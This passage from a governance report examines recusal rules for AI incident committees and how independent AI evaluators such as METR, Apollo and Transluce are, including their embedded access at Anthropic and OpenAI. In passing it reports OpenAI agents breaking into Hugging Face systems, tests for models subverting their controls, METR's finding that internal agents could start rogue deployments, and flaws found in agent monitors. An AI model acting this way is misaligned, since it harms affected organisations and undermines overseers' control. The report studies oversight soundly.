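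Invited specialists can join discussions, review other people's drafts and help write the section on how people are exposed to the substance. They cannot chair a meeting or subgroup, write about the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation, whether the group decides by vote or by consensus. Covering consensus matters because a rule that only required abstaining from votes would make little difference in a committee that rarely votes.

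IARC also defines conflicts broadly. A scientist may have one because of research money that goes to their department or funding they expect in the future. IARC publishes the relevant interests, and in its list of participants for one meeting, *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), it invited readers to report conflicts that the list had missed.

Companies can also sponsor observers, who have fewer rights than invited specialists. Under IARC's rules, an observer may speak only if the chair asks them to, and takes no part in drafting or evaluation. According to the disclosures in the 2018 list, one observer worked for a consulting firm that the American Beverage Association had paid for preparing comments and for the trip.

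Cogliano and colleagues, who all worked for IARC, believed that this arrangement gave working groups both the best experts and impartial evaluations, but they offered no test of that belief. An invited specialist can still influence colleagues by speaking with authority, and there may be no one who disagrees and knows the subject as well.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) separates companies from the decision later. It has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it needs help from the companies involved. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency can make a manufacturer or airline a "party" to an investigation. The company's engineers then join fact-finding groups, each led by an NTSB investigator.

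Under the guidance that comes with the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that these engineers sign, they help to compile field notes, sign them and write down any objection that the group can't resolve. They can comment on the draft factual report, but the NTSB investigator doesn't need their agreement. NTSB staff then analyse the facts without the company. The company may submit its view of the cause, which the NTSB adds to a public file, but it can't interact with the board's members at the public meeting where they decide on the final report.

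The NTSB's rules also restrict who represents a company and what they do with the information:

- Lawyers and people who represent insurers or claimants cannot take part.
- Where practicable, the company must send people who were not directly involved in the accident, under NTSB's *Parties to the investigation*.
- The company may not withhold relevant information.
- Its engineers need permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation.
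- The company may not comment publicly on possible causes before the final report, and the NTSB can remove it for breaking the rules.

The arrangement also has a safety benefit, because a manufacturer that learns of a fault early can start to fix it. Its weakness is that a party helping to gather the facts can influence the analysis through what gets recorded. If Alder's engineers persuaded a group to record every detail of the customer's confusing instruction but few details of the agent's stop control, those analysing the incident might later blame the customer. NTSB investigators can resist this because they know aircraft well and lead every group. A volunteer committee on AI would need staff with similar knowledge of AI systems to copy this arrangement.

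### Barring people from the committee

Advisory committees of the US National Academies usually exclude conflicted experts from the start. The Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) bars a person from joining if the committee's work could "directly and predictably" affect their finances or their current employer's. It also bars paid consultants to an affected organisation. Investments worth less than $15,000 don't count as conflicts, and neither do diversified funds.

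The Academies can make an exception only for "unavoidable" conflicts, where they have failed to find anyone else who has the required expertise, is available and has no conflict. They must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the committee's report. Members must also disclose relevant ties from the previous five years, but these do not disqualify them. POGO (2021) objected that the policy still let people with potentially problematic interests and relationships serve.

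The European Union applies a similar ban to the scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for any AI provider as an employee or having a contract with one during their two-year term. The rule ends with the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity", so someone could argue that it allows a harmless contract. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) stated the ban without that qualification.

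The EU panel is large enough that replacing a member is practical. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 experts, most of them academics, and the Commission considers possible conflicts when assigning them to tasks. It can also dismiss a member and appoint someone from a reserve list. Members' declarations of interest are public. Companies contribute through a separate Advisory Forum, so no serving member should have been employed by a developer when the panel met in October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

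The EU bar doesn't expressly cover shares or past employment, although members must declare any interest that might compromise them. It also concerns the expert's own contracts, so it doesn't clearly exclude someone whose employer sells services to an AI developer.

Applied to the invented committee, the rules would have very different effects:

| Rule | Alder's two members | Birch's and Cedar's three members |
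|---|---|---|
| Japan Esophageal Society | Do not vote | Do not vote, as competitors |
| IARC | Answer questions and review drafts, but do not write or decide the findings | Probably the same, if the findings would set a precedent for their own agents |
| NTSB | Alder's engineers supply and check facts, then leave | Have no part, because their products were not involved |
| National Academies | Barred, unless nobody else has the expertise | Barred too, if the findings could directly and predictably affect their employers' finances |
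| EU scientific panel | Barred | Barred |

### The Alder case from selection to publication

Recusal normally begins after a committee has chosen a case, when Alder's members may already have steered it towards an incident at Birch. The NTSB largely avoids this problem in aviation because Congress requires it to investigate every civil accident. Separate groups of scientists from health agencies and research institutions advise IARC on its priorities. The AI committee could study every incident above a certain level of harm, or let the seven members who don't work for developers choose by published criteria. Without such criteria, even an innocent choice can look suspicious. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel did not explain why its report gave priority to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some prominent panel members.

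The committee needs the agent's logs and someone who can explain them. Alder should send engineers who neither ran the agent nor handled the incident. Alder's two committee members are poor witnesses because they would be questioned by colleagues they will work with again the following month. The committee has no legal power to make Alder cooperate. If Alder refuses, the committee can say so in its report and rely on the customer's records, but the findings will be weaker.

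Alder would have a good reason to withhold the logs if staff from its competitors, Birch and Cedar, could read them, because the logs may contain trade secrets. A few outside experts could instead examine the logs under a confidentiality agreement and give the committee a summary.

Members without ties to any developer then write the account of what went wrong. Alder's members lose access to the drafts and to colleagues' messages about them. Engineers from Birch and Cedar can still answer technical questions, preferably in writing so that others can see what they contributed.

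Alder receives only the factual chapter for fact-checking and has perhaps ten working days to reply. If it shows that the customer's stop command arrived at 14:07 and not 14:02, the authors should correct the time. Alder should not be able to remove the conclusion that a better control would have stopped the agent sooner. If Alder and the authors can't agree on a fact, the report can give both versions. Alder can also submit its own analysis for publication alongside the committee's.

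After the vote, the committee publishes the count, the names of the members who recused themselves and the stages they missed. Someone with no ties to Alder decides whether each deletion that Alder requests protects a real secret. Alder sees the conclusions when everyone else does. But if the authors find a fault that could cause more harm, they should tell Alder immediately so that it can fix the agent.

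### Counting the votes

The committee approves a report by a two-thirds majority, but its rules need to say two-thirds of what.

| Arrangement | Votes needed | Votes against that block approval | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve members vote | 8 of 12 | 5 | The five developer employees, without help |
| Alder's two recuse, and two-thirds of those voting is enough | 7 of 10 | 4 | Birch's and Cedar's three, with one ally |
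| Alder's two recuse, but approval still takes eight votes | 8 of 10 | 3 | Birch's and Cedar's three, without help |
| Two independent substitutes replace Alder's two | 8 of 12 | 5 | Birch's and Cedar's three, with two allies |
| All five developer employees recuse, and two-thirds of those voting is enough | 5 of 7 | 3 | Any three of the remaining members |

If approval always takes eight votes, each recusal has the same effect as a vote against. Alder's members could appear to act properly by recusing themselves, yet do as much to block a critical report as if they had stayed and opposed it. If all five developer employees recused themselves, only seven members would remain and the committee could not approve anything.

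Recusal also makes it harder to pass a report that is too favourable to Alder. With all twelve members voting, the five developer employees need three allies to reach eight votes. Once Alder's two employees leave and the threshold drops to seven, the other three developer employees need four.

Of the arrangements in which some developers still vote, using substitutes most weakens the developers' power to block. But the committee needs a list of qualified substitutes before a case arises, because otherwise the members choosing substitutes can pick people who already agree with them.

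### What recusal misses

Rivals also have reasons to distort the findings. If a harsh report would send some of Alder's customers to Birch, Birch's employees have an interest in making it harsh. But if the report would bring Birch $2 million in new business and also lead to a standard that obliged Birch to spend $5 million on its own stop controls, Birch would be better off protecting Alder. Birch's employees may also be lenient because they expect Alder's to return the favour when Birch has an incident.

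These motives may not cancel out. The FDA data do not show that competitors judge fairly, because the members with several ties were outside experts, not employees of a single rival. Cogliano and colleagues recommend identifying the pivotal issues before a meeting, since a finding about one substance can set a precedent for others that work similarly. The AI committee could ask which other companies' agents use the same kind of stop control as Alder's. If Birch's and Cedar's do, employees of both companies should also stay out of the findings, though they could still vote on the wider standard.

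Shared funders are harder to see than employers. Besides scientists, FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, many of whom help run advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked who funded those groups. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from a drug company. At 11% of the meetings, a representative's group received money from the sponsor of the drug under review.

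The FDA treats such a tie as an "appearance issue" rather than a conflict that requires recusal, and it can issue a waiver that lets the member take part. Kanter and Mankowitz report that the FDA issues these waivers at 27% of meetings and has never posted them. The relevant section of its disclosure form, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed votes, but their figures show how a rule about members' personal income can fail to cover money that goes to their organisations.

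The same could happen on the AI committee if a charity's largest donor owned a tenth of Alder. A professor who once worked for Alder might still hold its shares. Neither interest would appear on a list of members' current employers. Declarations should therefore cover members' shares and their organisations' main funders.

Recusal can also remove the person who understands the incident best. A committee can still use that person's knowledge by questioning them as a witness, as the NTSB does, or by letting them advise without a vote, as IARC does. It needs to publicly explain each exception that goes further, or it may start to call every inconvenient conflict unavoidable.

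### Delegates who represent countries

Recusal works best when members speak only for themselves, but a national delegate speaks for a country. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, has an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). Japan's nominee is the chief technology officer of Sony Group (UK government, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*). If Sony were the case study and its executive stepped aside, Japan would have no voice on the panel.

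Japan could send a substitute, which would remove the personal conflict. But the substitute would present the same national position, and in standards bodies such as ISO, the company may have helped write that position. The company's employees therefore need to step aside from the national committee as well. Even then, a government may want to protect a company that provides jobs, taxes and prestige. Excluding every country with a leading AI developer would remove that interest, but it would also exclude the governments best placed to act on the findings.

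In NTSB investigations, foreign governments' representatives have rights under an international aviation agreement and don't have to sign the form that company engineers sign, but the limits on sharing information still apply to them.

International bodies would do better to separate the experts who make the findings from the governments that respond to them, as Morse and colleagues proposed for the UN panel. Experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the main report, and a council of 40 countries could add dissenting footnotes. The council could change the text only by a two-thirds majority. Working groups of 15 to 20 people would include at most three experts with industry ties. If a group of 15 needs a two-thirds vote to approve a report, blocking one takes six votes, so those three experts would need three other members to vote with them.

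Under the proposal, governments could still weaken a finding, but only with a large majority. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the IPCC's most serious independence problem. A footnote such as "Japan disagrees" is less harmful than weakening the finding, because readers can see both the finding and who objected.

### A model recusal clause

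The clause below was written for this report, based on the rules and evidence above. No organisation has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It suits committees whose members serve in a personal capacity.

1. Before joining, and whenever their circumstances change, members declare their jobs, contracts, shares and grants connected with AI developers, including those of the past five years. They also declare their close family's interests and their employer's main funders. The secretariat publishes the declarations, leaving out relatives' names.
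2. People with no current tie to a developer choose the cases, using criteria that the committee has already published.
3. A member has a conflict if the organisation under study employs or pays them, if they own shares in it, or if it or one of its major shareholders is a main funder of their employer. Employees of a competitor also have a conflict if the findings could affect the competitor's business. An independent conflicts officer settles doubtful cases and publishes the reasons.
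4. Conflicted members do not chair, draft, read unpublished drafts, attend discussions of the case or take part in the decision, whether the committee votes or decides by consensus. They do not discuss the case privately with other members.
5. The organisation under study appoints technical staff to supply evidence and check the factual account. It does not appoint lawyers or, where it can avoid it, people who were directly involved. It may submit its own analysis, which the committee publishes.
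6. If a conflicted member has knowledge that nobody else can supply, the conflicts officer may let them answer specific questions on the record. They leave before the committee discusses the answers.
7. The conflicts officer fills empty seats from a reserve list that the committee approved before the case arose. If no substitute is available, approval takes two-thirds of the members who vote, and at least half of the committee's seats must take part.
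8. The final report names the members who stepped aside, their interests and the stages they missed. It also gives the vote count and every exception that the conflicts officer allowed.

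## How independent are today's AI evaluators?

Recusal works for a person who has a tie to the company under study, but not when the evaluator's whole organisation needs that company's cooperation. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model, its training records or its safeguards only if the developer gives them access, so even an evaluator that takes no money could lose that access by publishing an embarrassing report.

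### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. On its website, METR lists donors including charitable foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and mentions a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. That would include OpenAI, which had an incident that METR staff investigated. METR also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

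METR accepts large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. With $71 million in committed donations, it could presumably buy many of these tokens and depend less on developers. But it would still need developers to give it access to unreleased models, however much money it raised.

METR has other potential conflicts of interest besides access. It prototyped an approach in which developers base their safeguards on measurements of what a model can do, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. When METR judges one of those policies, it faces a mild version of what accountants call a self-review threat. Its donors could also influence it, since a charity that raises money to study loss of control may find it easier to raise more after alarming results than after reassuring ones. METR's donor list omits amounts, so it doesn't show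 how much METR depends on any one donor.

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Unlike METR, it charges for its work. Apollo says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients for a fair market price because it believes evaluators deserve proper pay. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in that developer's evaluation.

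Charging for evaluations is not obviously worse than doing them for free. Some of the pollution auditors in Gujarat skipped measurements because their fees didn't cover the work. METR avoids that problem because donors fund it, but there may not be enough donors to pay for every evaluation that developers and governments want.

Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave and builds tools for other researchers. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that neither the lab nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for a six-week assessment there, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

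*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes how former OpenAI employees founded AVERI to set standards for AI audits. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits to use models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. When someone asked whether DeepMind had paid for an AVERI audit, Miles Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for the work.

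Commercial firms are entering the field too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, whose software analyses what happens inside a model. Goodfire's independence looks the weakest of the group. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Goodfire will publish some of its findings and may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work resembles consulting more than assurance.

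### Standards for the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, concerns the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. SecureBio based its rules about fees, methods and unfavourable findings on AEF-1. Transluce plans to rely on the standard when it documents the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Readers need to know these conditions because evaluators can report the same finding from very different evidence. "We found no sign of deception" is weak evidence if the evaluator spent two days with a public model, and much stronger if it spent four months with the training records.

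However, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves cannot force a developer to share its files. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can appeal and tell the public, but it can't overrule the decision.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
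|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the developer, and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
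| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software watches every AI agent inside the company. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the software and accept the developer's word that it covers every agent. At AAL-2, the auditor would look for internal records that confirm the coverage. An auditor at AAL-4 could also tell whether someone had falsified the records.

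Besides cooling-off periods, the paper recommends protecting independence by requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and by setting standard terms of engagement, which would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Findings would also lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model.

Share ownership is the simplest tie to prohibit. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because an evaluator that works in the developer's office on the developer's computers depends on the developer for its workplace and equipment.

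### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

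METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how the models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

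Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News describes a three-tier system in which METR is so far the only evaluator at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval but see less than METR does. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

That condition may conflict with SecureBio's own rule that developers may not remove unfavourable findings. The two are compatible if Anthropic withholds permission only to protect confidential information. But a company that can refuse permission could also suppress an entire report without asking for any deletions.

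METR's team works at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but an important difference is that a bank cannot send its regulator away.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, also objects to the comparison. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get teams of resident examiners, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Krell offers no measurements, but METR has already had this problem at OpenAI.

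In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

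### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI negotiated a separate scope with each.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the largest pilot. Six Apollo employees will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look for signs that training rewards subversion, try to provoke subversion in tests, and search for attempts during internal use. They will also check whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice an attempt.

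Apollo knows this subject unusually well, partly because its earlier research with OpenAI included stress-testing the company's training methods for preventing scheming. That experience should help Apollo find faults, but it also creates a familiarity threat, since Apollo may have helped refine some of the methods it will now judge.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation are good enough.

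The table compares the METR programme at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
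| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves a list of employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | A few narrow categories, which METR can describe and dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
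| Delay | No approval step before publication | OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI receives the report before release and can request a delay |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | Apollo generally charges a market rate | None, but OpenAI pays for computing |

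Apollo's rule about employees could keep important information out of its reports. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend, and Apollo can find no record of it, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account unless OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting some rule of this kind, because employees can be mistaken and an auditor shouldn't publish rumours. But this rule lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm stories that embarrass it.

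The restriction on Transluce keeps the public from reading about the models that may matter most, since a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's managers will see them. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. Transluce has promised to report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected the conclusions.

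Developers have a good safety argument for some delay in publishing assessors' findings. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly, because criminals could exploit it. But a developer could use the same argument to hold back a finding that would not help an attacker, and after a long delay the report might describe a model that nobody uses any more. A fixed limit on the delay would reduce that risk.

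### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, which employees use to message one another, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

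Mother Jones objects that OpenAI approves members of the assessment teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent company has sued OpenAI. But Transluce, which has more reason to avoid offending OpenAI, also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

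OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not show that the pilot matches Altman's promise. Starting small also has ordinary security benefits, since any outsider with access could leak a trade secret or lose a laptop. thezvi thinks OpenAI broke the promise, but he still welcomes the programme and calls the choice of partners credible. His more serious complaint is that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR, by contrast, can publish on that question at Anthropic.

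The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees added to the doubts. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, all three were closely involved with that investigation and were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three have since said that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak called it an "awkward overpromise". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors still had to negotiate small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

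Former employees may be bitter, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. Either way, the dismissals could have a harmful effect on the employees who remain. An employee who isn't sure what counts as inappropriate sharing will probably say less to an evaluator, even about things the evaluator is entitled to know. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling employees in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, and by letting them raise safety concerns without going through a manager.

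### What an evaluator risks by being frank

California legislator Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have told her they are careful about what they say "because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, but METR has described the same pressure in its own work.

Early in 2026 METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the project's design and smaller decisions along the way were affected by METR's need for good relations with the companies. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor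 especially relevant to the main conclusions.

Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is good editing, but METR decided which claims those were while it also wanted the companies to take part again. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main points, and METR mentioned redactions in the report only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore can't check METR's judgements.

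METR also let companies leave the project silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. If five companies joined a project like this and one left after receiving a very bad private report, the public report would describe only the four better companies, and readers might think too well of the whole industry. The option to leave probably made companies more willing to join, so METR may have had to choose between a flattering sample and none. A compromise would be to publish the list of participants at the start, so that companies could still leave but everyone would know they had.

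In the earlier inequality for auditors, *V* is the value of future work, which for an evaluator includes access to the next model. Another client can replace a lost fee, but only OpenAI can let an evaluator study its unreleased models.

Evaluators have published bad news despite depending on companies for access. METR concluded in its report that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, although it thought the agents could not yet make them highly robust. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff also tested the systems that monitor agents at Anthropic and at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, and METR published summaries on its website.

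The terms have not improved steadily, however. The companies in METR's early 2026 project had no right to approve the final report. A few months later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. METR disclosed this condition at the top of its summary, but readers can learn from it only that something might be missing.

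It is hard to measure how much evaluators soften their reports, because readers can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out. One possible test is to give two evaluators the same access and ask them to report separately. If one reports a serious problem that the other omits, the evaluator that omitted it would have to explain why.

### What more than 200 researchers asked for

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluation. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI. As Jefferson Public Radio reports, they urged developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety employees.

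Evaluators who sign such a letter would benefit from what they are asking for, but their requests are specific enough to compare with what the developers have done.

Anthropic comes close on editorial control and access, but only for METR. Its other evaluators get less information, and some need permission to publish. OpenAI has let in several groups, as the letter suggests, but the four have different terms and far less access than an employee has. If METR missed something at Anthropic, no other outsider would have the same access to find it. At OpenAI, four teams might each see part of a problem without any of them seeing all of it, particularly if their agreements prevent them from sharing evidence.

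The request for several groups also best addresses evaluators' dependence on developers for access. A developer can end its relationship with an evaluator, but dropping one of four would be more conspicuous than dropping the only one, and the other three could report it. Each group would also have less reason to soften its findings if it knew that others were examining the same records, because they might publish what it left out.

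### Too few evaluators to go round

Providing every leading developer with several groups of evaluators would take many more qualified people than the field has. Six companies have promised to hire external auditors. A team of six at each, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would require 36 people. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, besides its leaders and its operations and policy teams. A team of six would not be large by the standards of bank examination.

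The work also needs many kinds of expertise. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues have written guidelines that list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects an evaluation may have to cover. They add that audits should examine a company's internal incentives as well as its models. Few specialists in training large models are also experts in mental health, and a specialist in either field may never have audited an organisation.

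Developers are among the few places where people learn how frontier models work, so it is hard to find experienced evaluators with no past ties to a developer. AVERI's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A person who left a developer last month knows its systems best, but may still own its shares and have close friends there. A two-year cooling-off period would weaken those ties, but much of the person's technical knowledge would be out of date by the end of it. For short projects, an evaluator could instead let recent leavers explain how a system works and have other people write the findings.

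Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract work or form consortia when no single organisation has enough expertise. A non-profit with experience of dangerous AI behaviour could work with an accountancy firm that knows how to examine a company's records. The partners would have to declare the clients of both organisations, or the accountancy firm's consulting contracts could create the conflict of interest that the non-profit had avoided.

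Evaluators will probably rely more on AI agents, which can read more documents than any team of people. But the investigators at OpenAI found their agents unreliable, and using agents could make evaluators dependent on developers in a new way. An evaluator might use a company's model to analyse that company's records, possibly with free tokens from the company. If the model tended to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour in itself, it might also overlook it in the records. The evaluator could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and checking a random sample of the results by hand.

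For now, the shortage gives the best evaluators some bargaining power. A developer that has promised outside scrutiny will struggle to convince anyone if well-known evaluators publicly refuse its terms. METR and its peers could agree on minimum conditions, such as the right to publish unfavourable findings and to disclose every request the developer refused. This would work only while developers could not keep their promises as easily by hiring a less demanding firm.

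## Can AI developers run their own standards body?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for frontier AI. If press reports are right, it would decide, among other things, who is qualified to audit them. The three companies could probably set it up sooner than Congress could pass a law. But without a law behind it, the body could not make other developers join or stop a member from releasing a model that failed its tests.

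The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry regulates its own members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by members' fees. The SEC, the regulator that oversees the PCAOB, also oversees FINRA.

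### From an essay to a working group

Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed such a body in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in June. The idea became prominent on 14 July, when *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, called for a US standards body under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

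Under this proposal, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

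Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful, and that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something stronger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he proposed a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block model releases from the start.

For a few weeks the government seemed likely to take part. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a version under the SEC. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry before the government got involved.

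On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. According to Outlook India's summary, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, one of the essay's proposals was that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards, with government involvement where necessary. The companies had already begun talks by then, people familiar with the talks told The Information (*Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*).

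OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). None of the three seems to have publicly confirmed more than this.

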